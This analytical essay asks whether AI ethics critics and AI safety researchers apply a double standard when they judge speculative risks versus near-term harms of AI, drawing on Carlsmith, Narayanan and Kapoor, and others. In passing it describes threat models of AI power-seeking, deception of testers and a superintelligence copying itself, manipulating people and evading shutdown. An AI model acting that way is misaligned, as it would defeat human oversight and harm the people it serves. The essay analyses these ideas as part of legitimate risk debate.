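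The example of the god is not a good objection, because the definition depends on what human research could settle. Nor did Narayanan and Kapoor claim that anyone knows the probability of nuclear war. But the point about decisive unknown facts is good. Intelligence about a planned invasion would greatly change a forecast of nuclear war, just as research on AI agents would change a forecast of misalignment. Most risks contain both kinds of uncertainty, so the definition works well for clear cases but gives no rule for the rest. The AI Futures Project ended with a milder claim than incoherence. It granted that the AI case was harder than the nuclear one and called the difference "more a matter of degree". Its members also argued that governments should prepare for speculative risks even if the distinction holds, but that claim is about action, not the definition.

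### Four harms from the authors' own list

Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about a dozen "large-scale and systemic" risks, including entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, massive job losses in specific occupations and the erosion of social trust. They wrote that these risks are "far more important" than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project replied that these risks fail Narayanan and Kapoor's own distinction, but it argued this only for social trust. The other risks need to be assessed separately.

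Discrimination by AI is not speculative under the definition. Amazon's recruiting program learned to mark down applications from women, which shows without further research that the risk of biased AI is not zero. It is still uncertain how common such bias will be and whether AI systems will discriminate more than the people they replace.

Surveillance is an equally easy case. Acemoglu's article cited the Chinese state's surveillance of the Uyghurs, and Alexander, who disputed much of the rest, agreed that this was "definitely happening". He added that electricity also helps the Chinese state watch people. That point affects how much of the blame belongs to AI, but it doesn't make the risk zero.

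Whether a prediction of job losses is speculative depends on how broad it is. Earlier technologies put lamplighters and hand weavers out of work, and the vacancy study found less hiring at workplaces exposed to AI, so a risk of heavy losses "in specific occupations" is very unlikely to be zero. The claim that AI will leave too few jobs for the workforce as a whole is speculative in the same sense as the asteroid, because some economists expect higher productivity to create enough new demand for labour, and research could eventually prove them right. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this stronger claim. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they said that rapid and widespread job displacement was unlikely.

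The objection succeeds for social trust. As the AI Futures Project noted, nobody knows whether AI will make people trust each other less or more. If the overall effect turns out to be an increase, the risk of erosion was zero all along, and research might establish that. Narayanan and Kapoor supported their list with the history of the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality. That precedent is relevant to labour and inequality but has little to do with trust. Social media is a closer precedent, but they acknowledged in the same essay that research on its harms "remains inconclusive and contested". They could answer that the effect on trust depends on choices people have yet to make, which would put it in the same category as nuclear war. But whether anyone builds and deploys a dangerous AI system also depends on such choices, so this answer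 would move catastrophic misalignment into that category too.

The definition covers one of these four harms and an exaggerated version of another. Whether it covers a harm also depends on how broadly a person describes that harm. "AI discriminates" is an observation, and so is "AI acts against its developers' intentions", since Narayanan and Kapoor counted toxic chatbot replies as everyday misalignment and noted that leading models had already shown some deception. "AI entrenches discrimination throughout society" and "misaligned AI causes a catastrophe" both go well beyond the recorded cases. A fair comparison would be between the two mild claims or the two severe ones. Comparing observed bias with predicted catastrophe makes the ethics side look better grounded than it is, though the gap between the mild and severe claims may still be wider for misalignment.

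A favourable review of the essay shows how easily present and anticipated harms get mixed. The review, in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, counted labour displacement and misinformation among the "here-and-now harms" of current generative AI and of the "newer, more powerful versions we will have soon". Harms from models that nobody has released are anticipated, however good the reasons for expecting them.

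### The reply that Narayanan and Kapoor declined to write

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they would not answer the AI Futures Project point by point. They considered the project's response, which they attributed to Alexander, a good-faith effort that "mostly talks past us". They thought he had misidentified what the disagreement was about, and expected a rebuttal to talk past him in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, and had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. They discussed a few of his points, such as self-improving AI and the limits of human forecasting, but not his objection to their definition.

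The same newsletter makes it harder to accuse them of trusting every prediction of social harm. They wrote that many risks people had thought imminent, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not materialised. They called AI's social impact over the next three to five years "anyone's guess" and thought technical progress easier to predict. This scepticism is consistent, but it also weakens their list, because if social effects are so hard to foresee, the erosion of trust is too.

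Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contains a principle that could justify treating some predictions differently. They argued that a government needs a stronger justification for restricting an activity when the harm is anticipated rather than demonstrated. The justification must be stronger still if the restriction falls on people not directly responsible for the harm, or if officials bypass the normal lawmaking process. On this view, requiring a licence for every powerful new model would need a strong justification, whereas strengthening social safety nets, which they had recommended in 2025, would not. The principle isn't specific to any one risk, so a ban on workplace monitoring software would face the same test if its supporters could only predict harm.

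This is a single standard, and a reasonable person could hold it. But it concerns what governments may do, so it gives no reason to believe a prediction about social trust more readily than one about misalignment, or to object to research on either. Narayanan and Kapoor support more research on AI risks, though they want more of it to study how people use and misuse the technology.

### The argument in premises

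Both of Alexander's replies contain parts of a more general argument, which in its strongest form runs as follows.

1. A critic dismisses the prediction that people will lose control of AI because nobody has observed that harm.
2. The same critic predicts other harms from AI that nobody has observed, and wants people to act on those predictions.
3. If the lack of an observed case is enough to dismiss one prediction, it is enough to dismiss any other prediction that lacks one.
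4. No other difference between the predictions, in the evidence or in what the critic asks people to do, justifies the different treatment.
5. The critic is therefore applying a double standard.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The third premise is hard to dispute, and the others are claims about particular people. Together, the premises cover the four conditions for a double standard.

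Acemoglu comes close to a double standard on employment. In the same article, he demanded "tangible costs" when judging the risk of superintelligence but relied on a forecast for much of his case about lost jobs. However, he also dismissed superintelligence on the grounds that almost all progress in AI had been on narrow tasks and had little to do with general intelligence. Alexander overlooked this when he said the article contained no argument except that AI does bad things now. The argument was weak, since Acemoglu gave no reason to expect progress to stay narrow, but it applied to superintelligence and not to lost jobs. Alexander showed that Acemoglu had overstated his evidence, which is a smaller fault than a double standard. He did not try to show that the case for superintelligence was as well supported as the finding that workplaces exposed to AI hire less, and he conceded the facts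 about surveillance.

The charge is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor because its first premise is false of them. They don't dismiss a risk merely because it hasn't happened yet. In the 2025 essay they praised "anticipatory AI ethics", which means identifying ethical problems as early as possible in a technology's life. They objected that the argument for catastrophic misalignment relies on untested assumptions, and they had much the same doubt about forecasts of mass unemployment. They are still inconsistent about social trust.

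The AI Futures Project made a better version of the charge against Narayanan and Kapoor, but only briefly. Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe as a guide to policy because such estimates lack both a reference class and a precise model. The AI Futures Project replied that nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, and that nobody should demand one before worrying about it. Narayanan and Kapoor could respond that they never put a number on that risk, but the same response would equally defend safety researchers who worry about losing control of AI without putting a number on it.

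### Whether the charge reaches AI ethics researchers

Alexander and the AI Futures Project were answering an economist and two computer scientists who have built their own account of AI's future. *Stochastic Parrots* is a better test of the charge against AI ethics because it is so prominent in the field. In 2021 the paper warned of harms that had not been recorded, including extremist recruitment with machine-written text. In their 2023 statement on the pause letter, the paper's listed authors dismissed "hypothetical risks", contrasting them with "actual harms".

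A harm that was only predicted in 2021 could have happened by 2023, so the authors could call it actual in the later text without contradicting themselves. But in 2021 their evidence about extremist recruitment came from a laboratory test, and they still wanted developers to consider such dangers before building larger models. If a risk could be set aside just because it was hypothetical, a developer in 2021 could also have set aside the risks they warned about.

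The authors have two reasonable defences. The first is that extremists already existed and wanted recruits, while the letter's warning about losing control of civilisation depended on a kind of system that nobody had built. This difference in evidence may be large enough to justify a different verdict. The second is that their statement was mostly about priorities, not evidence. Neither defence depends on the word "hypothetical", and the charge is fair when applied to that word, because much of what the authors had warned about was also hypothetical. They needed to say instead that the letter's risks were poorly supported or less urgent.

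The charge is even harder to extend to a whole community. If 40% of AI ethics researchers dismiss harms that nobody has observed and 50% predict such harms, it is possible that no researcher does both. In general, if a share *a* dismisses and a share *b* predicts, the smallest possible overlap is *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that number is negative. The published literature is little help in finding an overlap because, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count, only about 1.5% of ethics papers tried to discredit AI safety.

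A community can be at fault even when no single member is, if its institutions apply the double standard. For example, conference reviewers might accept papers that predict fraud or disinformation from a plausible mechanism, but reject papers on loss of control that have similar support. The DeepMind taxonomy shows that a leading AI ethics conference accepts predictions of social harm, but establishing the charge would also require comparing how reviewers treat submissions of both kinds. A joint statement by a professional body would also be evidence, as would a pattern of researchers criticizing colleagues for only one kind of forecast. Most researchers did not object to the 2023 statement, but this is weak evidence because most of them write about other things.

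Alexander was inconsistent on this point himself. He attributed Acemoglu's reasoning to "every single other person who writes articles on AI for the popular media" but gave no count of those articles. But when he went on to disparage much of the research on present-day AI harms, he stressed that this was only his own opinion and that the people who do represent the movement concerned with long-term AI risk take those harms very seriously.

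## The defence that near-term extrapolation is different

Defenders of AI ethics usually say that its predictions have better support than predictions of catastrophe. They argue that near-term predictions extend from harms people have already reported, depend on fewer and more familiar steps, resemble past events, and leave people time to check them and correct course. These are claims about evidence, so they have to hold for particular predictions and not just for the two fields in general.

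### Injuries that people have already reported

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation. They take long-term risks seriously but want policy to start from "democracy, rights, and lived impacts". AlgorithmWatch investigates discrimination by algorithms, the working conditions of people who train AI systems, and the spread of data centres into European communities. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They list AI's effects on workers, cybersecurity and privacy, along with biased decisions and misuse by authoritarian governments, and call these "existing risks, not hypothetical ones". Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, had made the same contrast in a statement in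 March 2023.

Testimony from people who have already been harmed is useful evidence for a forecast, and nobody can give such testimony about human extinction. A person who has lost a benefit because of an automated decision can describe how the loss affected them and whether any official would reconsider it. Investigators can compare the account with records and look for other people with the same story. If the same agency then buys a newer system for the same purpose, it is reasonable to expect similar harm unless something has changed. Testimony can also reveal harm that a test of the software would miss, because the harm often depends on what an employer or a police force does with the output.

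Testimony supports near-term predictions, but its absence is much weaker evidence against a predicted catastrophe than against a near-term harm. Suppose that a biased hiring tool has a 90% chance of drawing credible complaints within five years, and a fair one has a 20% chance. Five years without credible complaints would then be eight times as likely if the tool were fair, which is good evidence that it is. But if AI systems are going to escape human control in 2050, nobody should expect to find victims today. The present lack of testimony is about equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so it hardly changes the odds of catastrophe.

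Testimony also concerns the past, and a new technology may not follow the same pattern. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the social effects of powerful technologies emerge from complex interactions with people, which makes them hard to predict from the technology alone. Most observers did not foresee the spread of AI companions, or the "AI psychosis" that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to chatbots' excessive agreeableness. They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who published predictions for 2026 in 2021. They judge his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but his social ones wrong in their overall direction, as he conceded to one of them. One forecaster's record proves little, but if social effects are generally harder to predict than technical progress, that counts against this defence, because the part of a safety researcher's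 argument that predicts what AI systems will be able to do is then easier to get right than an ethics researcher's prediction of social harm.

The further a near-term prediction moves from the recorded cases, the more this weakens it. It hardly affects the prediction that a hiring tool will repeat the bias in a company's past decisions, because the setting and the likely victims are the same. It is a serious problem for predictions about new uses of AI. Richards and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of prediction. Their risks for "the foreseeable future" include economic disruption from the automation of creative and administrative work, yet they describe the whole list as "problems that are with us now". In 2023, large-scale economic disruption was still a forecast, and testimony from the first workers to lose jobs could not establish how far it would spread.

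### Fewer and more familiar steps

Each extra step in a prediction gives it another chance to fail. The DeepMind team's 2022 taxonomy predicted that language models would lead to more convincing email scams. For this to happen, the models must write good scam emails cheaply, and criminals must adopt the models. If, for illustration, the first step has a probability of 0.8 and the second has a probability of 0.8 given the first, the prediction has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

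Carlsmith's argument needs six steps:

1. By 2070, it becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
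4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability, assuming the earlier steps were true. This gave an estimate of about 5% in 2021, which he later raised to more than 10%.

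If an argument has six steps and each has a probability of 61%, the whole argument has a probability of about 5%. A reader could therefore find every step more likely than not and still give the whole argument a one in twenty chance. Raising each step to 68% roughly doubles the total, to about 10%. The number of steps matters even if each one is as secure as those in the scam example, since six steps at 80% give only 26%.

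People who expect disaster do seem to give longer arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI, and found that pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, more than optimistic or neutral ones. But the probabilities of premises should be multiplied only when the conclusion needs all of them to be true. If a speaker gives three separate reasons for the same claim, each reason makes the claim more probable.

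The steps towards catastrophe are also less familiar. Richards and colleagues write that the unknowns "grow exponentially" as forecasts reach further into the future. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and criticised many of their assumptions as speculative. They describe a common fault in such work as the "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase from the scholar Alfred Nordmann. For example, a writer might begin with "if machines became conscious, they might resist us" and then discuss the resistance as though it were coming, without giving reasons to think machines will become conscious. Many of the papers linked loss of control to mental states such as consciousness, and one predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality.

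This is a fair criticism of those papers, but Carlsmith's six steps do not require conscious machines. Bareis and colleagues also limited their review to publications in two academic databases, although they acknowledged that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their sample may therefore leave out some of the best arguments as well as some of the worst.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a more exact account of familiarity. His "technological horizon" covers the futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI and the social structures it will enter. An increase in email scams is well within it. Lazar explicitly asks whether "genuinely transformative" AI is also within it, so the concept does not exclude catastrophe by definition. He also has to defend ethics research about the future against the objection that its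 own predictions are shaky and predictably false.

Long lists of steps can make a risk look smaller than it is, because they describe only one route to the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If *E* is an existential outcome and *C* is one specified kind of catastrophe, the full probability is

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

Treating the probability of Carlsmith's route as the total risk assumes that the probability of existential catastrophe by any other route is zero. Suppose that Carlsmith's route has a 5% probability, and that if it does not occur there is a 3% chance of existential catastrophe by some other route. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 7.9%. Carlsmith says that he is studying a "very specific type of worry" and that there are others. Swoboda and colleagues describe a route through deliberate misuse. Researchers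 easily repurposed an AI system for discovering medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. This example falls far short of extinction, but it does not depend on an AI system having goals of its own.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead when the steps are correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if one weakness defeats them all. A sceptic who treats the safeguards as independent could therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

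Carlsmith's method avoids the simplest version of this mistake. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them is valid even if the steps are correlated. But such probabilities are hard to estimate well. To judge the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. The systems in that world are clearly capable and hard to control, which makes the fifth step more likely, but governments would also be alarmed, which makes it less likely. A forecaster who keeps thinking about today's world could set the probability too high or too low.

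Near-term predictions can also have more steps than they seem to. In *Why They Disagree*, 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker had left unstated. The *Stochastic Parrots* warning about extremism depends on five steps: the model has to write persuasive text, extremists have to use it, they have to fill their forums with it, recruits have to believe it, and some of them have to turn to violence. If each step has a 0.8 probability given the ones before it, the probability of all five is about 0.33. Each step is more familiar than a superintelligent machine, but the prediction is much less secure than the one about scams.

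Loi and colleagues even complain that longtermist methods favour short chains, though they admit that this claim needs empirical research. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, that this could stop countries from cooperating, and that they could then fail to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI. They may be right, but a person who accepts their chain cannot reject Carlsmith's simply because it is long.

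Some of the steps towards catastrophe are also familiar. Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument that AI can threaten humanity only through ordinary human failings, such as recklessness or bad regulation, and that measures against those failings would therefore be enough. They doubt the conclusion, partly because people may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. But if the premise is right, a catastrophe would depend on much the same carelessness and commercial pressure that AI ethics researchers already study.

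Any argument may contain a mistake, including one meant to reassure. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that a risk estimate must include the chance that its own argument is flawed. Its main example is the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, and it notes that experts had missed a significant flaw in the safety argument for an earlier collider. Suppose a critic's argument puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6%, which is six times the critic's figure. The same correction would lower a very high estimate, so it tends to bring the estimates of confident people on both sides closer together.

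### Similar past events and precise models

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for treating the two kinds of prediction differently. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic: induction from a reference class, deduction from a reliable model of how something works, and subjective judgment. They think subjective judgment still needs support from one of the other two.

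Car insurance is an easy case for induction because insurers have records of many similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the estimate by only 20%. Political events are harder to predict this way. When forecasters asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction through AI is much harder still to predict. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these gives the probability that anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

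A good model can make up for the lack of a close precedent. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a modern global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts. This example matters to the charge of a double standard because Narayanan and Kapoor accept an estimate for a catastrophe that no living person has witnessed. They object to AI estimates because the unknowns concern technological progress and government, for which no comparable model exists.

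Forecasters' judgments differ widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38%, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

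A good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second greatly exaggerates very rare dangers, yet reliably detecting the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which could push the estimates up.

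These are strong reasons not to treat 5%, or any other figure, as a measurement. But some of the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor listed in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute fail the same tests. Nobody has a precise model of the "erosion of social trust", and it has no obvious reference class. A forecaster could choose television, the telephone or social media, and would get a different answer from each. No track record would show who is good at predicting trust across a society, and people who already worry about technology may be more likely to study the subject. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) analyses failures of social and political institutions that "may emerge" as AI spreads, and these would be just as hard to put a number on.

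Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of existential risk in public policy, but not to making them as academic work, which is a narrower position than their critics sometimes suggest. They concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", and they are more willing to use forecasts of economic effects and technical milestones, which are less unusual. This reasoning fits some near-term predictions well, but not predictions of every social harm. It fits predictions that machines will replace workers in a particular occupation, for example, because there are many past cases.

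Freitas Groff (2023) tried to supply the missing reference classes. The estimated chance that artificial general intelligence would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes were used and how they were interpreted. The estimated chance that it would control the resources humans now control ranged from 5% to 60%. Freitas Groff concluded that there was a "non-speculative case for concern", but that most of the classes did not make extinction more likely than not. These estimates weaken the claim that no relevant classes exist. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, since the highest figure for extinction is more than 1,600 times the lowest and the analyst's choices determine the answer.

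Researchers have also tried to model the risk. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers and risk analysts have long used them for other hazards. A fault tree makes the assumptions easier to see and criticise, but someone still has to provide the probabilities, and the paper says that the risk "remains poorly understood".

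Even where a reference class exists, it only provides a starting point. The AI Futures Project notes that the world has had one nuclear conflict in about 80 years, but a forecaster who relied on that rate alone would ignore a president announcing a nuclear attack on live television. It also cites an article about COVID-19 from 3 March 2020, in which the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated the rapid spread of the virus, from "base-raters", who relied on the fact that the world rarely changes very quickly. Both groups were using past events, and the growthers were right. The AI Futures Project admits that it could be accused of cherry-picking, and mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. The COVID-19 example shows that a person can call a danger speculative by choosing one set of precedents over another, but not that growthers are usually right.

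### Checking a prediction in time

The last part of the defence is that near-term predictions can be checked sooner. An employer can audit a hiring tool after a year, stop using it and apply what it learned to the next one. Bareis and colleagues write that the futures in the existential risk debate "can neither be proven or disproven" and that people can only judge how plausible they are.

Richards and colleagues take a view that is hard to reconcile with that one. They argue that there are "checkpoints" on any path to extinction and that "we will know in advance" when the risk is becoming more credible. They reason from the ways one species has driven another to extinction: competition for resources, hunting or overconsumption, and changes to the environment. AI systems now depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A system that could do without people would need automated mines,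 shipping, power stations and chip factories, and society would see each of these coming. If this is right, some observations would make the danger more or less credible, so the prediction can be tested, at least in part.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, state the checkpoints argument as formal premises and find two weaknesses. One is that checkpoints may be useless once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money in financial markets, break into secure networks, manipulate people and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This objection depends heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than humans at almost everything. It shows that people should not count on controlling such a system, but gives no reason to think that one will exist.

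Their objection to earlier checkpoints needs fewer assumptions. To stop in time, people must recognise that they are about to build a dangerous system and cooperate to prevent it. Developers have found it hard to predict which abilities a new model will have, and research into a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. As for cooperation, no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. These are good reasons not to wait for an obvious warning. But the difficulty of recognising a dangerous system also counts against confident predictions of catastrophe, because people might mistake a harmless system for a dangerous one.

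Many near-term predictions are no easier to check than long-term ones. "Erosion of social trust" has no date and no agreed measure, so almost any later survey could seem to support it. Technical forecasts also depend on finding a good measure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. The combined forecast was 96%, though the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. They agreed with the forecast but thought it had little value for policy. A question that is easy to settle may miss what people care about, whether that is trust, inequality or intelligence.

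The argument for catastrophe also includes claims that researchers can test before any catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Others are that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some of these systems will seek power. Researchers can look for all of this in existing systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. Researchers cannot safely test in the same way whether power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity, or whether this would be an existential catastrophe.

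Carlsmith's 5% estimate is a product of the probabilities of six steps, so evidence that halves the probability of any one step also halves the total, to 2.5%. If each step had a probability of 0.61, proving the first four would raise the total only to 0.61 × 0.61, or about 37%, and the last two steps would still depend on judgment. Tests of the early steps could therefore refute the argument by showing that one of them is false, but they could not fully confirm it.

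### Differences of kind and of degree

People can learn from a biased hiring tool or from an AI system's failed attempt to escape control, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it. This is a difference of kind that better research will not remove. However, an event is no less likely because nobody could study it afterwards. The lack of a second chance may be a reason to act earlier as well as a reason to be suspicious of the forecast.

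Most of the other contrasts are differences of degree. Predictions vary in how many steps they involve, how close their precedents are, and how well they can be tested along the way. These differences can justify a large gap in confidence. The prediction that a hiring tool will repeat its employer's past bias has better support than Carlsmith's conclusion on all three counts, so a critic can believe the first and doubt the second without being inconsistent.

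But the ranking does not follow the boundary between the two fields. AI safety researchers also predict that AI systems will deceive the people testing them, a prediction that depends on few steps and that researchers can check by experiment. AI ethics researchers and their allies also predict that AI will erode trust across society, which has no agreed measure and no close precedent. A critic using this defence has to apply it to each prediction separately, and some predictions of social harm will do no better than the prediction of catastrophe.

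## Critics who fault speculation on both sides

If some predictions of social harm are no better supported than the prediction of catastrophe, blaming only one field for speculating makes little sense. Several researchers criticise particular ways of making predictions and find the same faults on both sides. Most of them work in or near AI ethics, so they are criticising their own colleagues too.

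### Warnings that repeat the marketing

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology in society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes it as criticism that depends on hype and also adds to it. A company announces that its product has some remarkable power, and a critic believes the company and describes the damage this power could do. The critic then has no evidence if the company had none, and every repetition of the warning also advertises the product.

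Vinsel's example was research on disinformation. Some researchers had accepted the industry's view that recommendation algorithms could largely control what people buy and how they vote. Raji and colleagues cite several works that found the algorithms had little such control. Cambridge Analytica, a firm that sold personality profiles of voters, was "barely better than chance" at giving individuals the right personality scores. Lazar makes a similar criticism of Shoshana Zuboff's predictions about behavioural control.

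Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, gives an example from US politics. Companies sell software that supposedly recognises emotions from faces, although research has repeatedly contradicted the theory that each emotion has one uniform expression. In 2021, Senator Jeff Merkley worried that such software would help governments pick out dissidents in public with extreme accuracy. That worry might lead to a ban on using the software at protests. But employers could still reject applicants because of meaningless scores, and the ban would support the sellers' claim that the software works.

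The senator's warning left out the harm that software can do when it does not work, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the software works, and a 50% chance that a government would use a working version against dissidents. The probability of that harm is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Suppose also that if the software does not work, there is a 40% chance that employers will use it anyway and turn away good applicants. The probability of that harm is 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. A critic who accepts the sellers' claim that the software works will study only the first harm, although the second is much more likely in this example.

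A warning is not criti-hype merely because a company would agree with part of it. Bender and colleagues based their warning about extremist text on an experiment with GPT-3 rather than on advertising for it. Carlsmith's premise that very capable AI will become feasible by 2070 resembles what AI companies tell their investors, but a forecaster can also reach it from test results. To support the charge, a critic has to show that the prediction has little evidence behind it apart from the company's own claims. Even that would show only that the prediction is unsupported, which doesn't make it false.

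Others object to the attention such warnings attract. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, interviewed Jascha Bareis, a political scientist who helped found a research group on hype. Bareis argued that people who criticise a sensational claim also help to stage it and draw attention away from older, less exciting problems. He admitted that his group was still looking for a way round this. In the same interview, the journalist Marché Arends named narratives she considers especially harmful, including that superintelligence exists and that AI will take everyone's jobs. She was therefore criticising both a staple of AI safety and a common warning about AI's social effects. But Bareis's argument about attention applies equally to accurate and false warnings, so it can't help tell them apart.

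In April 2024, Vinsel criticised how critical scholars choose their subjects, an argument the education researcher Neil Selwyn recounts in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Vinsel argued that many scholars who say they care about vulnerable people study "barely existing" technologies that have hurt few of them. New products are interesting to write about, and they bring citations, book contracts and grants. He wants scholars to begin with known suffering, such as unsafe housing or a lack of medicine, and then ask what part technology plays in it. He praises Julia Ticona, who met workers in insecure jobs in places like phone shops and petrol stations and learned how they used their phones. They drew her attention to the harm of depending on technology in an unequal labour market, whereas researchers usually worry about people who lack access to it.

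Selwyn applies the criticism to his own field. He has felt tempted to write about emotion detection and brainwave headbands in classrooms, although hardly any schools use them. If many researchers give in to that temptation, the number of papers on a harm is a poor guide to how common that harm is.

Waiting until a technology is widespread also risks more harm. Selwyn gives facial recognition and self-driving cars as examples of hyped technologies. Raji and colleagues had already described a man whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial match, and fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. A scholar who studied only the most common sources of suffering might have ignored both technologies until more people were hurt.

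### Harm from systems that fail

Raji and colleagues argue that much of the debate about AI ethics rests on the unstated assumption that AI systems work. Auditors of hiring software, for example, mostly check whether it selects protected groups at no less than four fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. They rarely check whether the software can identify good workers. A program that picked applicants at random and happened to choose 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women would pass the audit, because the rate for women is 90% of the rate for men.

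To show what people miss when they make this assumption, the team began with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of a technology presented as AI or data-driven had led to the reported harm. They sorted the causes into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures after release and false claims about what a product could do.

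An algorithm in Michigan falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, and one of them, a father of two young children, had to file for bankruptcy. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating by international students on an English exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas, though it lacked the expertise to check the results. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won. Anyone could have foreseen these harms by asking how often the existing systems were wrong, without imagining more powerful AI.

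The cases do not show how often AI fails, because the team chose them for having failed and did not count the systems that worked. Some of the failed systems were also much simpler than a language model. But the cases are good evidence that organisations will deploy faulty software and act on its results.

Raji and colleagues also called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", because an AI system has to work before it can work too well. They made much the same point about the fear that language models would produce highly realistic misinformation, though they conceded that this was a credible threat, so they applied the same standard to both fields. However, they said the fear of losing control presumes that the industry can make AI systems pursue any clearly stated objective. Carlsmith's argument assumes nearly the opposite, that developers will find it hard to control what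 capable systems pursue. It requires systems that are good at gaining power, but they need not do what they are told.

In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow recalls growing up afraid of nuclear war. He says people then feared a catastrophic malfunction, in which an automated system mistook a flock of birds for missiles, rather than a computer deciding to kill everyone. Doctorow describes his new book as partly "criticism of the criticism", and thinks that people who call AI immoral in itself are treating it as an extraordinary technology. He is a determined critic of hype, but he also predicts that the AI investment bubble will burst with horrible results.

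Raji and colleagues' premise holds better for some tasks than for others in 2026. In 2022 they could cite a language model in Google's search engine that answered a question about seizures by recommending things people should not do. By 2025, Lazar was describing general-purpose models that could produce almost any content a talented person could, and the leading models of 2026 do long programming tasks and difficult mathematics. Critics can therefore no longer dismiss fears about powerful AI on the grounds that the technology does not work.

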